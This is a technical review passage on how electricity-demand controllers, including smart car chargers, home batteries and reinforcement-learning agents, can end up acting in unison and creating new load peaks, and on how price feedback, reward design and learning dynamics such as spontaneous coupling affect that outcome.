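These peaks appeared with every price series Krause and colleagues tried, including one made from closing values of the Dow Jones share index. The peaks depended on all consumers seeing the same fluctuations. Demand also depended on recent prices. It could vary more than tenfold at the same price, because few consumers still wanted electricity if an even lower price had just passed.

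The hundredfold peak depends on how rarely the consumers buy. A device that runs for a fraction f of the time can draw at most 1/f times its average load. This limit is about 1,000 for consumers who buy once in a thousand steps, but only 3.3 for heaters that run 30% of the time. Only about a tenth of the consumers buy at the hundredfold peak. The model also leaves out all demand that cannot wait. If postponable uses made up a tenth of a building's consumption and the rest stayed constant, a hundredfold surge in those uses would raise the total to about 11 times its average. That would still be far too much for most supplies, but few buildings contain many large devices that run so rarely. As in the battery model, the price is set beforehand and buying does not change it.

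### Car chargers and batteries in British homes

In a British trial described in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues collected records from smart car chargers in 96 homes. The households' tariffs typically made electricity cheap from 23:30 to 05:30. The company ev.energy scheduled the charging to suit those tariffs, without information about the load on the local network.

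The homes were spread over a wide area, so no single transformer supplied them all. The researchers simulated the peaks by feeding the real charging data into digital models of two networks, one with 120 homes and one with 205. They varied the share of homes with an electric car from 10% to 80%.

When 20% of homes had a car, a new peak formed at around 01:00. Between 20% and 30% it was about as high as the usual evening peak, and beyond 30% it was consistently higher. At its largest it reached 2.4 to 4 times the evening peak, depending on the network model. Voltage also dipped in the early morning.

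Samende and colleagues found the same 30% threshold in all 12 combinations of network, transformer size and car location, and suggest that it could be general. The agreement is limited evidence for this, because neither a larger transformer nor a different car location changes when cars charge. The threshold would probably change with charger size or tariff hours.

The chargers were also not fully separate, because one company issued all their commands. If every car had started charging when the cheap rate began, the peak would have come at 23:30. It came at 01:00, in what the researchers describe as the lowest-priced period in the aggregator's tariff structure. The company's scheduling method therefore probably contributed to the synchronisation alongside the tariff, and the trial cannot show whether chargers from 96 unrelated suppliers would have peaked as sharply.

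A randomised British study by Lopez Garcia, Metcalfe and colleagues covered 708 battery installations in low-income homes. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) summarises the result. Electricity was cheapest from 2 a.m. to 5 a.m. and most expensive from 4 p.m. to 7 p.m. After installation, the average household's grid imports peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% above the old evening peak. Because that figure averages many homes at the same hour, it measures demand that coincides across homes. The peak came in the first hour of the cheap period, which closely fits synchronisation through a shared price.

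The study used random encouragement, meaning that the researchers urged randomly chosen households to take part, which makes it easier to attribute the new peak to the equipment and tariff rather than to the kind of household that buys a battery. Metcalfe and Schein (2025) registered what appears to be the same trial, of solar panels as well as batteries, in *Warm Home Discount Industry Initiative Scheme*. According to BusinessGreen's *'Few better uses of public money'* (2026), which appears to report on the same work, the combination cut lower-income households' bills by two thirds. Households that save this much have little reason to worry about a 2 a.m. peak, since it adds nothing to their bills.

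Simulations that model devices in more detail mostly agree with the field data. Hirth's tables of earlier work include a model by Holmberg and colleagues (2023) of 1,977 American homes with heat pumps. When the homes responded to prices that changed every five minutes, the typical change in power at their substation between time steps grew from 101 kW to 870 kW. Brockmann and colleagues (2025) modelled Norwegian drivers who choose which nights to plug in. For 100 cars, the coincidence factor was 20% under a flat price and 54% when drivers were as sensitive to price as the model allowed. Much of the usual benefit of a larger fleet disappeared, as the variance formula would predict.

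### The objection from price feedback

Hirth thinks most of this literature exaggerates the problem. The wholesale price of electricity, which retailers pay, normally reflects the running cost of the most expensive power station needed each hour. If millions of batteries charge at 3 a.m., more expensive stations have to run and the price rises. A battery could then save money by charging at 2 or 4 a.m. instead. This price feedback spreads charging out until no battery can gain by moving to another hour.

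Almost every earlier study of home batteries found a new local peak, but none of the 18 simulations he reviewed allowed charging to affect the price. His own simulation has 100 households behind one transformer and 190,000 copies of that local grid to represent Germany. Half the households have solar panels, and up to 50 of the 100 also have an 8 kWh battery with a power of 4 kW. The price in each hour is:

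p = aR³ + ε

R is the national demand left over after wind, solar power and batteries, and a is a constant fitted to German prices in 2025. The remainder ε is the part of the observed price that R does not explain. Hirth measured the local peak as the average load in the busiest 1% of hours.

With prices fixed at their historical values, batteries created new peaks once 15% to 20% of households had a battery. When half of households had one, the local peak was 83% higher than with no batteries. When prices responded to charging, the same batteries lowered the peak by 6%. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026), a companion preprint on cars, reports an even larger difference after adjusting for the extra electricity that cars use.

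| Result with batteries or price-optimised cars in half of households | Fixed prices | Responsive prices |
|---|---|---|
| Change in local peak, home batteries | +83% | −6% |
| Hours a year with the whole battery fleet at full power in the same direction | 169 | 7 |
| Correlation between the hourly output of two batteries | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Change in local peak, cars | +260% | +5% |

The correlation falls because price differences between hours become smaller. Trading with the grid is then profitable less often, so a battery's best plan depends more on its own household's consumption and sunshine, which differ from house to house.

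On a single winter night with fixed prices, all 50 batteries charge at 4 kW in the cheapest hour, which adds 200 kW to a background load of 78 kW. The transformer then carries 278 kW, compared with a previous peak of 169 kW.

With responsive prices, the batteries fill the overnight dip in national demand. Treat the dip as a V whose sides have a slope of r = 3.9 GW per hour. The batteries fill it from the bottom until demand is level, because level demand means an equal price in every charging hour. Filled to a depth D, the triangle is 2D/r hours wide and holds D²/r of energy. All the home batteries in Germany together would take E = 76 GWh, so:

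D = √(rE) = √(3.9 × 76) ≈ 17 GW

Each of the 190,000 local grids takes an equal share, about 91 kW. Adding that night's background load of 68 kW gives 159 kW, slightly below the old peak. The full simulation gave 163 kW. The batteries' rated power does not appear in the formula. They could charge in about two hours but spread their charging over several more hours, using less than half their rated power in the busiest hour.

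This is a strong objection to simulations that combine national adoption with fixed prices, because they assume that a large share of a country's homes can respond to a price without changing it. It is a weaker objection to the British field data, which come from time-of-use tariffs that set the cheap hours in advance.

### Clusters and posted prices

Price feedback works across a whole electricity market, while a transformer serves one neighbourhood. If batteries are concentrated in a few wealthy suburbs, the national fleet may be too small to change the price much, even though each of those suburbs has a large fleet. In Hirth's formula, halving the number of local grids with batteries raises the charging peak in each remaining one by a factor of √2. The 91 kW charging peak rises to 128 kW, and the transformer carries 196 kW, 16% above the old peak. Hirth obtains the fixed-price result when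 only one grid has batteries.

Large batteries also weaken the protection, as do billing rules that charge a household only for its net monthly consumption. Either could leave the peak somewhat higher than without batteries, but the increase with responsive prices never exceeded 25% in his runs. Earlier work on car charging is a little less reassuring. Only four of the 38 simulations in his review of it included price feedback, and one of those, by Verzijlbergh and colleagues (2014), still found that cost-minimising charging raised the peak on a Dutch cable by 47%.

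Under the usual real-time tariff, a retailer announces the next day's hourly prices, which stay fixed while the batteries respond. Feedback then works only if retailers or traders predict the response and build it into their bids. Hirth's simulations assume that they predict it correctly, but in the car paper Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not.

A bad price prediction can make charging oscillate between hours. Suppose 100 identical batteries each need one hour of charging, and the market has only two cheap hours. The price is 10 cents at 2 a.m. and 10.1 cents at 3 a.m., plus 0.05 cents for every battery that charges in that hour. On the first night, the retailer ignores the batteries' effect on the price and announces 10 and 10.1 cents. All 100 charge at 2 a.m., which raises the true price in that hour to 15 cents. The retailer then announces 15 and 10.1 cents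 for the second night, so all 100 move to 3 a.m., and on the third night they move back to 2 a.m.

A balance exists with 51 batteries at 2 a.m., 49 at 3 a.m. and a price of 12.55 cents in both hours. But if the retailer announces equal prices, no battery has a reason to prefer either hour, so nothing makes them split 51 to 49. A difference of a hundredth of a cent would send them all to the same hour. Hirth acknowledges this problem for identical batteries, and his simulations avoid it by calculating the balanced outcome directly. Batteries with different costs or sizes would not all switch at the same price difference, so a varied fleet is easier to predict.

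Price feedback also changes the kind of synchronisation. When one battery's charging affects the price another pays, the price couples the batteries as well as acting as a common driver. In Hirth's simulations this coupling leads devices to act at different times, but in the two-hour example, where it acts a day late, it moves the whole group back and forth together.

### One building on a fixed tariff

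The fixed-price result applies to a single building on a fixed tariff. Hirth (2026), in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*, applies the fixed-price equations to time-of-use tariffs because a tariff set in advance does not respond to charging. The same equations apply to one local grid in a large market, because the grid has too few batteries to move the price. Hirth does not extend the argument to individual buildings, but doing so seems safe because a building is usually smaller than a grid of 100 homes.

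His equation for the new peak is simple:

new peak = background load in the cheapest hour + combined rated power of the devices

The new peak exceeds the old one whenever the devices' combined power is greater than the headroom, which is the old peak minus the background load in the cheapest hour. Battery capacity affects only how long the new peak lasts. The size of the price difference does not matter either, provided it is large enough to make waiting worthwhile.

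The imaginary office has a daytime peak of 220 kW, a supply limit of 250 kW and a tariff that drops at 10 p.m., when the background load is 80 kW. The basement battery charges at 100 kW, and twelve cars left overnight charge at 11 kW each, or 132 kW together.

| Devices that start at 10 p.m. | Total load |
|---|---|
| Battery only | 180 kW |
| Chargers only | 212 kW |
| Battery and chargers | 312 kW |

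Either system alone would keep the building below its old peak, but together they exceed the supply limit by 62 kW, even though neither responds to the other. Replacing one supplier's controller with another's would not prevent this if the new one also waited for the cheap rate.

The equation gives the worst case. Some cars will arrive full or leave early, the battery may already hold solar energy, and a controller that spreads charging over the whole night would lower the total. In the British data, however, the new peaks were well above the old evening peaks despite such differences between homes. A building has fewer devices than a neighbourhood, so two or three large ones can be enough to create a new peak.

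Switching the office to an hourly wholesale price might not solve the problem, because price feedback levels net demand across the whole market, not in each building. Hirth's model keeps local peaks low by assuming that every local grid takes a proportional share of the charging in every hour, but nothing ensures that a single building will spread its charging this way. If several hours have the same low price, and the software for the battery and the chargers both pick the earliest, the office still draws 312 kW. Demand across the market could stay level despite this peak if another building chose a later hour.

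## Neural-network controllers that act alike because they were trained alike

A cheap rate at 10 p.m. synchronises controllers only if they respond to it in the same way. A written rule such as "charge when the price drops" makes the response easy to predict, but a neural network could respond in many ways. Similar training makes it much more likely that networks from two suppliers will pick the same hour, even if the suppliers have never been in contact. The evidence for this comes from simulations, mostly of groups of homes rather than of several controllers in one building.

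### Degrees of separateness

"Separately built" covers a wide range of cases, which the table orders by how much the controllers have in common. Weights are a neural network's adjustable numbers.

| What the controllers share | Example | What can still make them act differently |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | One supplier's network, copied to every unit | Their current readings |
| The algorithm and the reward | One product that trains a new network in each building | Readings, training data and random starting weights |
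| The reward and the forecasts | Two suppliers that both minimise the bill on one tariff | All of these, plus the algorithm |
| Only the building | Ventilation that controls air quality, and a battery that trades on price | Almost everything except outside signals |

Controllers that share one set of weights are copies of the same network, so given the same readings, they take the same action or have the same probability of taking each action. The hotel described earlier shares one network across 104 cooling units.

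The order is a rough guide, because different training data can make two controllers diverge more than different algorithms do. A battery controller trained in a house without solar panels may behave quite differently from an otherwise identical one trained next door in a house with them. In the imaginary office, the battery and the chargers have different hardware and suppliers, but if both minimise cost on the same tariff, they belong in the third row of the table rather than the fourth.

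### Why separate training can lead to the same policy

Training moves a policy towards whatever earns the most reward. The best policy depends on the reward, the tariff and the equipment, not on the algorithm used to search for it. Two good algorithms working on the same problem should therefore end up with similar policies, unless several policies are about equally good.

When the reward is the electricity bill, the best policy is usually an extreme one. The bill for controller i is:

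cost_i = Σ p_t x_i,t

where p_t is the price in hour t and x_i,t is the energy bought in that hour. Moving one kilowatt-hour from a 20-cent hour to a 10-cent hour saves 10 cents, however many other controllers do the same. The best plan moves everything it can into the cheap hours. The combined peak does not appear in any controller's reward.

Suppose each of the twelve cars in the office garage needs 22 kWh, and the cheap rate lasts eight hours. The chargers can draw 132 kW for two hours or 33 kW for eight. With the battery charging as well, the first plan produces the 312 kW peak calculated earlier, while the second stays within the supply limit at 213 kW. The bill is the same for both plans, so a reward equal to the bill gives them the same score.

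Better training can make peak demand worse. A half-trained controller misses some of the hours when electricity is cheap, and if each controller makes different mistakes, their demand is spread out. Further training removes these mistakes, so the controllers concentrate their demand in the same cheap hours.

That still doesn't explain why they would all charge at the start of the cheap period. When several start times cost the same, copies of one network will choose the same one, but networks trained separately could choose differently. A deadline may still push them all towards an early start, because learners try random actions during training, and one that waits until 4 a.m. has less time to recover from a bad action before the car leaves.

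### Two hundred households with one policy

*Continuous Multiagent Control using Collective Behavior Entropy for Large-Scale Home Energy Management* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives an early and clear example of a cost-saving policy that raised peak demand. The simulation covered 200 households and used consumption data from the American Midwest. Each household had solar panels, a home battery and an electric car, and electricity was cheapest from midnight to 8 a.m. Every hour, a policy set how much electricity to trade and how fast to charge or discharge the car, which had to be at least 90% charged when it left in the morning. The reward was the negative of the electricity cost.

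The simple rule they used for comparison charged each car as soon as it came home, regardless of the tariff, and did not use storage. The table gives some of their results, averaged over 20 runs.

| Controller | Electricity cost in the test period | Average daily peak |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | $263,195 | 1,360 kW |
| Learner designed for a single household | $113,674 | 1,249 kW |
| Best cost-saving learner | $67,372 | 1,433 kW |
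| Learner with a reward for unpredictable actions | $88,351 | 1,195 kW |
| Best cost-saving learner plus a penalty on collective full-rate charging | $74,559 | 876 kW |

The learner that saved the most money cut the bill by 74% compared with the rule but raised the daily peak by 5%. The cars charged together at high power between midnight and 1 a.m. and made little use of the rest of the cheap period. The increase is modest, partly because the rule also made many cars charge at similar times. More importantly, the learner used the tariff far better than the rule without easing the load on the network at all.

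The learner designed for a single household had a lower peak than the rule, so a cost reward does not always produce a higher peak. It also had the highest bill of any learner in the study. The low peak and high bill would fit the idea that imperfect training spreads demand, but the learner's algorithm differed in other ways, such as being able to choose from only five charging levels.

The best learner also received a prediction of how much the whole neighbourhood would buy, sell and charge. Adding this prediction cut costs by 9.5% but raised the peak slightly, from 1,422 kW to 1,433 kW. Information about the other households did not reduce the peak, because the reward included no incentive to use it that way.

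Price feedback was too weak to keep the controllers from acting alike. Households could trade with each other at a better price than the grid offered, so the price they paid depended on what the others did. But the formula Sun and colleagues used capped that price at the grid's tariff. If nobody is selling at midnight, the price is the same however many households are buying.

### A penalty on charging together

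An earlier method from the same line of research rewarded each household for unpredictable actions. It cut the peak by 12% compared with the same algorithm without that reward, but it caused another peak between 4 and 6 a.m. Some cars had discharged during the cheap period because this made them less predictable, and they then had to recharge.

Sun and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty from the reward:

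penalty = β / (D_group × D_full)

D_group measures how far a household's policy is from the average behaviour of all the households, and D_full measures how far it is from charging at the maximum rate. Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty was meant to discourage all the households from charging at full power at once, while allowing a few cars to charge fast or all of them to charge slowly. The formula does not strictly guarantee this, because the penalty also becomes large when only one of the two distances is close to zero.

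In the simulations, it led the cars to charge at moderate rates from midnight to 6 a.m. The peak fell by 39%, to 876 kW, while the electricity cost rose by about 11%. With β above 10, the peak fell to about 500 kW, but households lost much of their savings.

The study's main limit is that all 200 households trained and used one shared policy. The results show what could happen if every home used one supplier's product, but are weaker evidence about products from 200 suppliers. The penalty also depends on this arrangement, since each household's reward requires data about everyone's actions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a household might do better by leaving the scheme and cutting its own bill at the neighbourhood's expense. A supplier that competes on savings would have the same incentive.

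Sun and colleagues also trained a learner with a different algorithm and a fixed list of possible actions. The cars it controlled charged mainly between midnight and 2 a.m., with a daily peak of 1,360 kW. If half the households had used each algorithm, their charging would probably still have overlapped in the first hour after midnight, which suggests that some variety in algorithms would not remove the peak. The researchers did not test this mixture, and one team trained both learners on the same data.

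### One learner in each home

Studies that train a separate network for each home have had more encouraging results. *MERLIN* (2023) simulated 17 real houses in Fontana, California, nearly all with working solar panels and each with a 6.4 kWh battery. Each battery had its own learner, and all the learners used soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy during training.

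A fixed rule, used for comparison, charged every battery between 9 a.m. and noon and discharged it from 6 p.m. It raised the neighbourhood's peak load above the level without batteries. The controllers that learned separately brought the peak below both levels and smoothed the load, although none had information about the other homes.

Each home had its own learner, but all the learners used the same algorithm, network size, training settings, reward, tariff and weather data. The fixed rule also chose all their actions for the first five months of simulated training. Most of the differences between their policies therefore had to come from each home's own consumption and solar output. Those differences were sometimes large. In one house the solar panels produced nothing, and the learner kept the battery empty.

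The researchers also copied one home's trained policy to all the others and let the copies continue training for a simulated year. The average daily peak was roughly 10% higher than with policies trained from scratch in each home, and ramping, the total change in load from hour to hour, was about 29% higher. This is the study's closest approach to a direct test of whether separate training matters, and it suggests that training from scratch in each home helps. But electricity costs were also about 11% higher, so some of the harm may have come from policies that did not suit their new homes rather than from the policies being more alike.

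The main test used the same year of data as training, which favours the learning controllers. When the researchers trained on five months and tested on the other seven, the peak was only 2% higher than with a full year of training, but ramping was 11% higher.

### Moving in unison and lowering the peak

Separately trained controllers sometimes still acted at the same time. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Control of Residential Battery Storage for Demand Response*, Sajid, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a separate controller for each of two homes from the same Californian neighbourhood. The batteries charged and discharged in "near-perfect unison", yet the combined daily peak was 16% lower than without batteries, and ramping was 26% lower.

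Sajid and colleagues call this emergent coordination. By the stricter definition used here, it is synchronisation through a common driver, because neither battery could affect what the other's controller observed. The simulation left out the limits of the local grid. The researchers warn that dozens of real batteries discharging together could disturb the local voltage.

Acting in unison lowered the peak in California and raised it in the Midwestern simulation mainly because of when the devices charged. The Californian batteries filled around midday, when the solar panels produced more than the homes used. Suppose a house generates 3.5 kW, uses 1 kW and charges its battery at 2 kW. It still exports 0.5 kW, so a street of such houses can charge at once without drawing from the grid. At midnight, by contrast, all the power for charging a car has to come from the grid, a home battery or another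 car.

The reward helped as well, because in both Californian studies it penalised taking power from the grid while the battery still held energy and exporting power before the battery was full. Both penalties encourage a controller to store its own solar energy. Electricity cost about the same from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. as it did overnight, so the tariff did not push charging into the night.

The effect also depends on the equipment. A home battery mostly shifts existing demand, whereas an electric car adds new demand. The simulator also prevented each battery from supplying more than its home was using, so a simultaneous discharge could not send a surge into the grid. The fixed rule in *MERLIN* shows how much timing matters, because it put the same homes and batteries on a common schedule but made them charge in the morning, when the neighbourhood's demand was already near its peak.

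### Rewards that are meant to reduce peaks

Designers can add a term for peaks to the reward as a remedy, but the term's exact formula matters. Nweye and Nagy (2024), in *Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking in Grid-Interactive Buildings*, tested such a term with the batteries of two simulated Texan homes. At each step, the reward fell in proportion to the homes' combined demand. An extra kilowatt therefore lowered the reward by the same amount in a quiet hour as in a busy one, so over a day the reward penalised total energy use more than peaks.

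In a 17-day test, the learner lowered the peak on four days and raised it on three, while a hand-written rule lowered it on ten days and never raised it. The formula may not be the only reason the learner did worse, since the learner had just 13 days of training data.

In *Enhancing energy management in grid-interactive buildings*, Pinto, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2022) trained a separate learner for each of four buildings, a restaurant and three blocks of flats, with chilled- and hot-water storage tanks. Part of each learner's reward penalised the sum of the squares of the four buildings' loads, which made high loads count more.

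Take two buildings that each need 30 kWh and have two hours in which to buy it.

| Plan | Each load squared, then added | Combined load squared in each hour, then added |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy in the same hour | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Each buys in a different hour | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Each spreads its purchase evenly | 900 | 1,800 |

The penalty used for the separate learners corresponds to the middle column. It rewards each building for flattening its own load but not for avoiding the other's busy hour. This can be enough if every building can spread its demand. The learners' peak was 14% below that of a rule-based controller, compared with 10% for a single central controller, whose penalty squared the combined load. But two buildings that cannot spread their loads could keep peaking together without incurring any extra penalty.

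### When an incentive ends

A rebound peak is a new peak in demand that forms when many devices shift their use to the same cheap or permitted period. In *MARL-iDR*, van Tilburg, Siebert and Cremer (2023) found one in a simulation of 25 households, each with its own neural network. An aggregator, a company that manages the flexible demand of many homes, used another network to offer payments for reducing consumption. Each household's network weighed the payment against the inconvenience of delaying appliances or turning down the air conditioning. The households' preferences differed because the researchers assigned each one a random tolerance for delay.

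On one July day, demand without the scheme would have reached 102.7 kW. The payments kept it mostly below the target of 80% of peak demand until they stopped at about 7 p.m. Demand then rose to 90.7 kW. In one household, the washing machine and the car charger started soon after the payment fell to zero.

The households' different preferences could not prevent the rebound. Preferences affect how long a household will wait while it is being paid, but once the payment ends, further delay brings only inconvenience, so the best action for every household with an appliance waiting is to start it immediately. Van Tilburg and colleagues explain that the aggregator's network could not detect whether the day's peak had already passed. A comparison method with full information about the households continued the payments until 8 p.m. and avoided the rebound.

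The scheme still reduced the average daily peak over July from 86 to 74 kW, and even the rebound peak was lower than the original one. As in Sun's simulation, the rise came when a shared signal changed for all the homes at once, though here each home had its own network.

### Controllers from different developers

None of these studies combined controllers from different developers; in each, a single team chose the algorithms and rewards. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Demand Response in Urban Energy Systems* (Schaap, 2024) compared several algorithms in neighbourhoods of increasing size but never mixed them in one neighbourhood. Separate learners did better than a central one during training, but in the larger neighbourhoods the two did about equally well on new data. The separate learners may have adapted too closely to the training data, which is a reason for caution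 about results from homes whose data the learners have already seen.

The simulator may partly explain why mixtures of different controllers are missing from these studies. *MERLIN*, Schaap and the studies by Sajid, Pinto and Nweye and their co-authors all used CityLearn, and *MERLIN* noted that this simulator applied one control architecture to all buildings. A test of separately built controllers would need to assign different algorithms, rewards and training data to different devices, then compare the combined peak with that of identical controllers.

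Published research also gives developers a common starting point. The *MERLIN* researchers worked in Texas and California, and Sajid's team worked in China. Both used soft actor-critic, networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, the same tariff, data from the same neighbourhood and rewards with the same two penalties. If two suppliers built controllers from these papers, they could truthfully describe the controllers as separate, but the batteries might still charge at the same time.

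## Controllers that learn from one another's effects

Controllers that two suppliers trained in entirely different ways could still become linked after installation if they kept learning. Each would adjust to what the others had been doing, as in the earlier example of learned coordination between the office's battery and car chargers. Economists have developed much of the theory of this process, usually to study pricing algorithms.

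### Learning while the others learn

Independent learners are controllers that each learn while treating the others as part of the environment. A charger policy that learns this way treats the battery's evening discharge as a regular event, even though the chargers' own actions may change when the discharge happens.

Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, shows how such a controller updates. It keeps a number Q(a) for each action a, which estimates the long-run reward from that action. After each decision it changes one of these numbers:

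Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r + γ max Q − Q(a)]

Here a is the action just taken and r is the reward that followed. Max Q is the highest of the learner's current estimates, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. The estimates for all other actions do not change. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random, in case another one has become better.

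This is the simplest version, with no memory of earlier rounds. Most versions keep separate estimates for each situation, and deep Q-learning uses a neural network to calculate those estimates.

If the other controllers follow fixed policies, Q-learning eventually finds the best response to them. Banchio and Mantegazza point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) that no such guarantee exists when the others are learning too. The same action can earn a different reward next month because another controller has changed its policy.

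### Two heating games

Suppose two neighbouring zones each need one heating session a day, in an early or a late slot. A separate learner chooses each zone's slot, without information about the other's choice. A zone loses less heat while its neighbour is warm, so heating costs each zone 8 if they use the same slot and 10 if they use different slots. In a second version, the building also pays a charge on its peak load, which adds 4 to each zone's cost when both heat at once. This raises the cost of sharing a slot to 12 per zone, while the cost of using different slots stays at 10.

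Let p be the probability that the neighbour chooses the early slot. In the first game:

cost of early = 8p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 2p

cost of late = 10p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 2p

The early slot is cheaper when p is above ½, so each learner does best in the slot that its neighbour uses more often. As each learner moves towards its neighbour's slot, it makes that slot cheaper for the neighbour too, and the two end up heating together. The peak charge changes the costs to 10 + 2p for the early slot and 12 − 2p for the later one. The early slot is then cheaper only when p is below ½, and the two end up heating at different times.

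The Q-learning update produces both patterns from experience alone. In this example, α = ½, γ = 0 and the reward is the negative of the cost. In the first game, every estimate starts at −9. If the learners choose the same slot, the reward of −8 raises their estimates for it to −8.5, and both choose it again. If they choose different slots, each learner's estimate for its chosen slot falls to −9.5, and each tries the other slot the next day. Eventually a random choice puts them in the same slot. In the second game, every estimate starts at −11. If the learners choose different slots, their estimates for those slots rise to −10.5 and they stay there. If they choose the same slot, their estimates for it fall to −11.5 and both leave it.

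If both controllers leave a slot at the same time, they meet again in the other one. Two copies of one program that break ties the same way would keep moving together and pay 12 every day, much like the batteries that follow a badly predicted price from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. and back. A single random choice by one of them ends this by putting them in different slots. They then pay 10, each one's estimate for the slot it has just used rises above its estimate for the other, and both stay where they are. Chance decides which zone gets the early slot, so two identical buildings could settle into opposite patterns.

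The first game probably exaggerates the benefit of a warm neighbour. At 23 W per degree, the earlier figure for a closed wall, a zone would lose about 0.23 kWh to a neighbour five degrees colder during a two-hour session, compared with roughly 10 kWh to the outdoors. The saving is therefore nearer 2% than 20%, and ordinary changes in the weather could easily keep a learner from detecting it.

Peak charges are much larger. *One Agent per Zone* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study of an office building, used a tariff of $26 per kilowatt of each month's highest load. Under that tariff, two 10 kW heaters that ran together at the busiest moment, instead of taking turns, would add $260 to the month's bill. But a monthly charge gives a learner little feedback, because once the heaters have set the month's peak, running together again costs nothing extra until the next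 month.

### Spontaneous coupling

In both heating games, neither learner could do better by changing its choice alone. Banchio and Mantegazza found that independent learners can also sustain an outcome that each could improve for itself by changing only its own choice. They attribute this to what they call spontaneous coupling, a statistical link that arises between the learners because each one's reward depends on the actions of all.

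Their main example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate, but each always gains by defecting. Two players with $2 each decide at the same moment whether to put their money into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, a player earns:

| | The other invests | The other keeps its $2 |
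|---|---|---|
| Invests | $3.60 | $1.80 |
| Keeps its $2 | $3.80 | $2.00 |

Keeping the money pays more in either column, so two players who reasoned about the game would both keep it and earn $2. Banchio and Mantegazza had pairs of memoryless Q-learners play the game, choosing at random in 10% of rounds. When g was low, the learners kept their money. When g was high, they invested most of the time, but there were recurring periods when both kept their money.

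The cycle starts with both learners investing, which usually pays each $3.60. In 5% of rounds, each learner randomly keeps its money instead, which usually pays $3.80. Each learner's estimate for keeping slowly rises above its estimate for investing, and one learner switches first. The other's reward for investing then drops to $1.80. Because it invests in nearly every round, its estimate for investing falls quickly, and it switches too.

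Both now earn $2, and their estimates for keeping fall just as fast. Their estimates for investing hardly change, because each learner now invests in only 5% of rounds. Those estimates still reflect the period when both invested, so they soon exceed the estimates for keeping again, and both learners return to investing at almost the same time. Neither invests alone often enough to learn that doing so earns only $1.80.

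The two learners make their random choices independently, but their estimates are correlated because every reward depends on both actions. When the learners switch at nearly the same time, their estimates stay wrong in the same direction. Banchio and Mantegazza's formula, derived for learners that start with the same estimates, predicts that the learners favour investment about 99% of the time when g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1. Without that assumption the system is chaotic, although the simulated share of time spent cooperating is close to the formula's prediction.

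For learners that start alike, cooperation can last only if random choices are rare enough:

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At g = 1.8 the limit is 67%, far above the 10% or less that is usual in such studies. With more random choices, each learner would learn sooner that keeping the money always pays more.

This coupling arises because a learner updates its estimate for the action it is using much more often than its estimate for the alternative. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that coupling disappears if the learner updates both equally, for example by working out after each round what the other action would have earned. A model predictive controller does something similar when it scores several plans before choosing one, as Frison and Gölzhäuser's heat-pump controller does. Most controllers in published field trials are of this type, so they are probably less prone to spontaneous coupling, provided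 their predictions are accurate.

The same kind of dilemma could arise in a building. Two air handlers might share a chiller that can serve both well only if neither draws extra cooling. Each can keep its own rooms closer to the setpoint by drawing extra, but if both do so, both perform badly. Spontaneous coupling would keep both from drawing extra most of the time, which would benefit the occupants. Occasionally, however, both would start drawing extra at almost the same time, causing a surge in demand on the chiller that neither supplier had designed.

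Some economists attribute this behaviour more to poor exploration than to collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a paper by Abada and Lambin (2023) that takes this view of apparent collusion among Q-learners. The two accounts overlap, because spontaneous coupling also depends on the learners rarely trying the alternative. They differ mostly on whether to call the result collusion, a distinction that matters in competition law but does not affect the load on a chiller.

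### Randomness and simultaneous choice

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, studied the prisoner's dilemma with bandit algorithms, simpler learners that value each action at the plain average of the rewards it has brought. On their scale, a lone defector earns 1 and a lone cooperator 0. Let R be the reward when both cooperate and P the smaller reward when both defect. Let s_C be the share of a learner's cooperative rounds in which the other also cooperated, and s_D the share of its defecting rounds in which the other also defected. The average reward is R·s_C for cooperating and 1 − (1 − P)s_D for defecting, so cooperation has the higher average when:

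R·s_C + (1 − P)s_D > 1

If the learners' choices are unrelated, s_C and s_D add up to 1. Since R and 1 − P are both below 1, the left side is then also below 1, so defection always has the higher average. Cooperation can have the higher average only if the learners match each other's choices more often than chance.

How often the learners match depends on how randomly they choose. Douglas and colleagues proved that pairs that keep choosing at random at a constant rate never settle on cooperation, but pairs sometimes do if that rate falls to zero. For learners that test both actions at random for a fixed period and then commit to one, the probability of cooperation falls exponentially with the length of that period. Identical learners with no randomness always settle on cooperation, because they take the same action in every round and so only ever compare R with P.

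Two units with the same software and the same starting values would resemble that last pair, although differences between their rooms and sensors would soon make them diverge. Learners that differ somewhat can still cooperate. When Douglas and colleagues gave two non-random learners different exploration settings, 41% of 73,000 simulated games ended in cooperation. When one learner started up to 99 rounds before the other, the figure was 38%. Controllers installed a few weeks apart could therefore synchronise if they behaved like these learners.

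The finding on constant randomness seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose learners made random choices at a constant rate and still cooperated. The results probably differ because the two kinds of learner weight old evidence differently. A learner that uses a plain average gives every past round equal weight, so its estimates eventually settle. A Q-learner with a constant learning rate gives older rounds less and less weight, so its estimates keep changing with the other learner's behaviour. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes such learners as moving persistently between joint patterns, and it measures the share of time they spend cooperating rather than where they settle. A building controller has to partly discount last winter's data, so the Q-learner is probably the better model for it.

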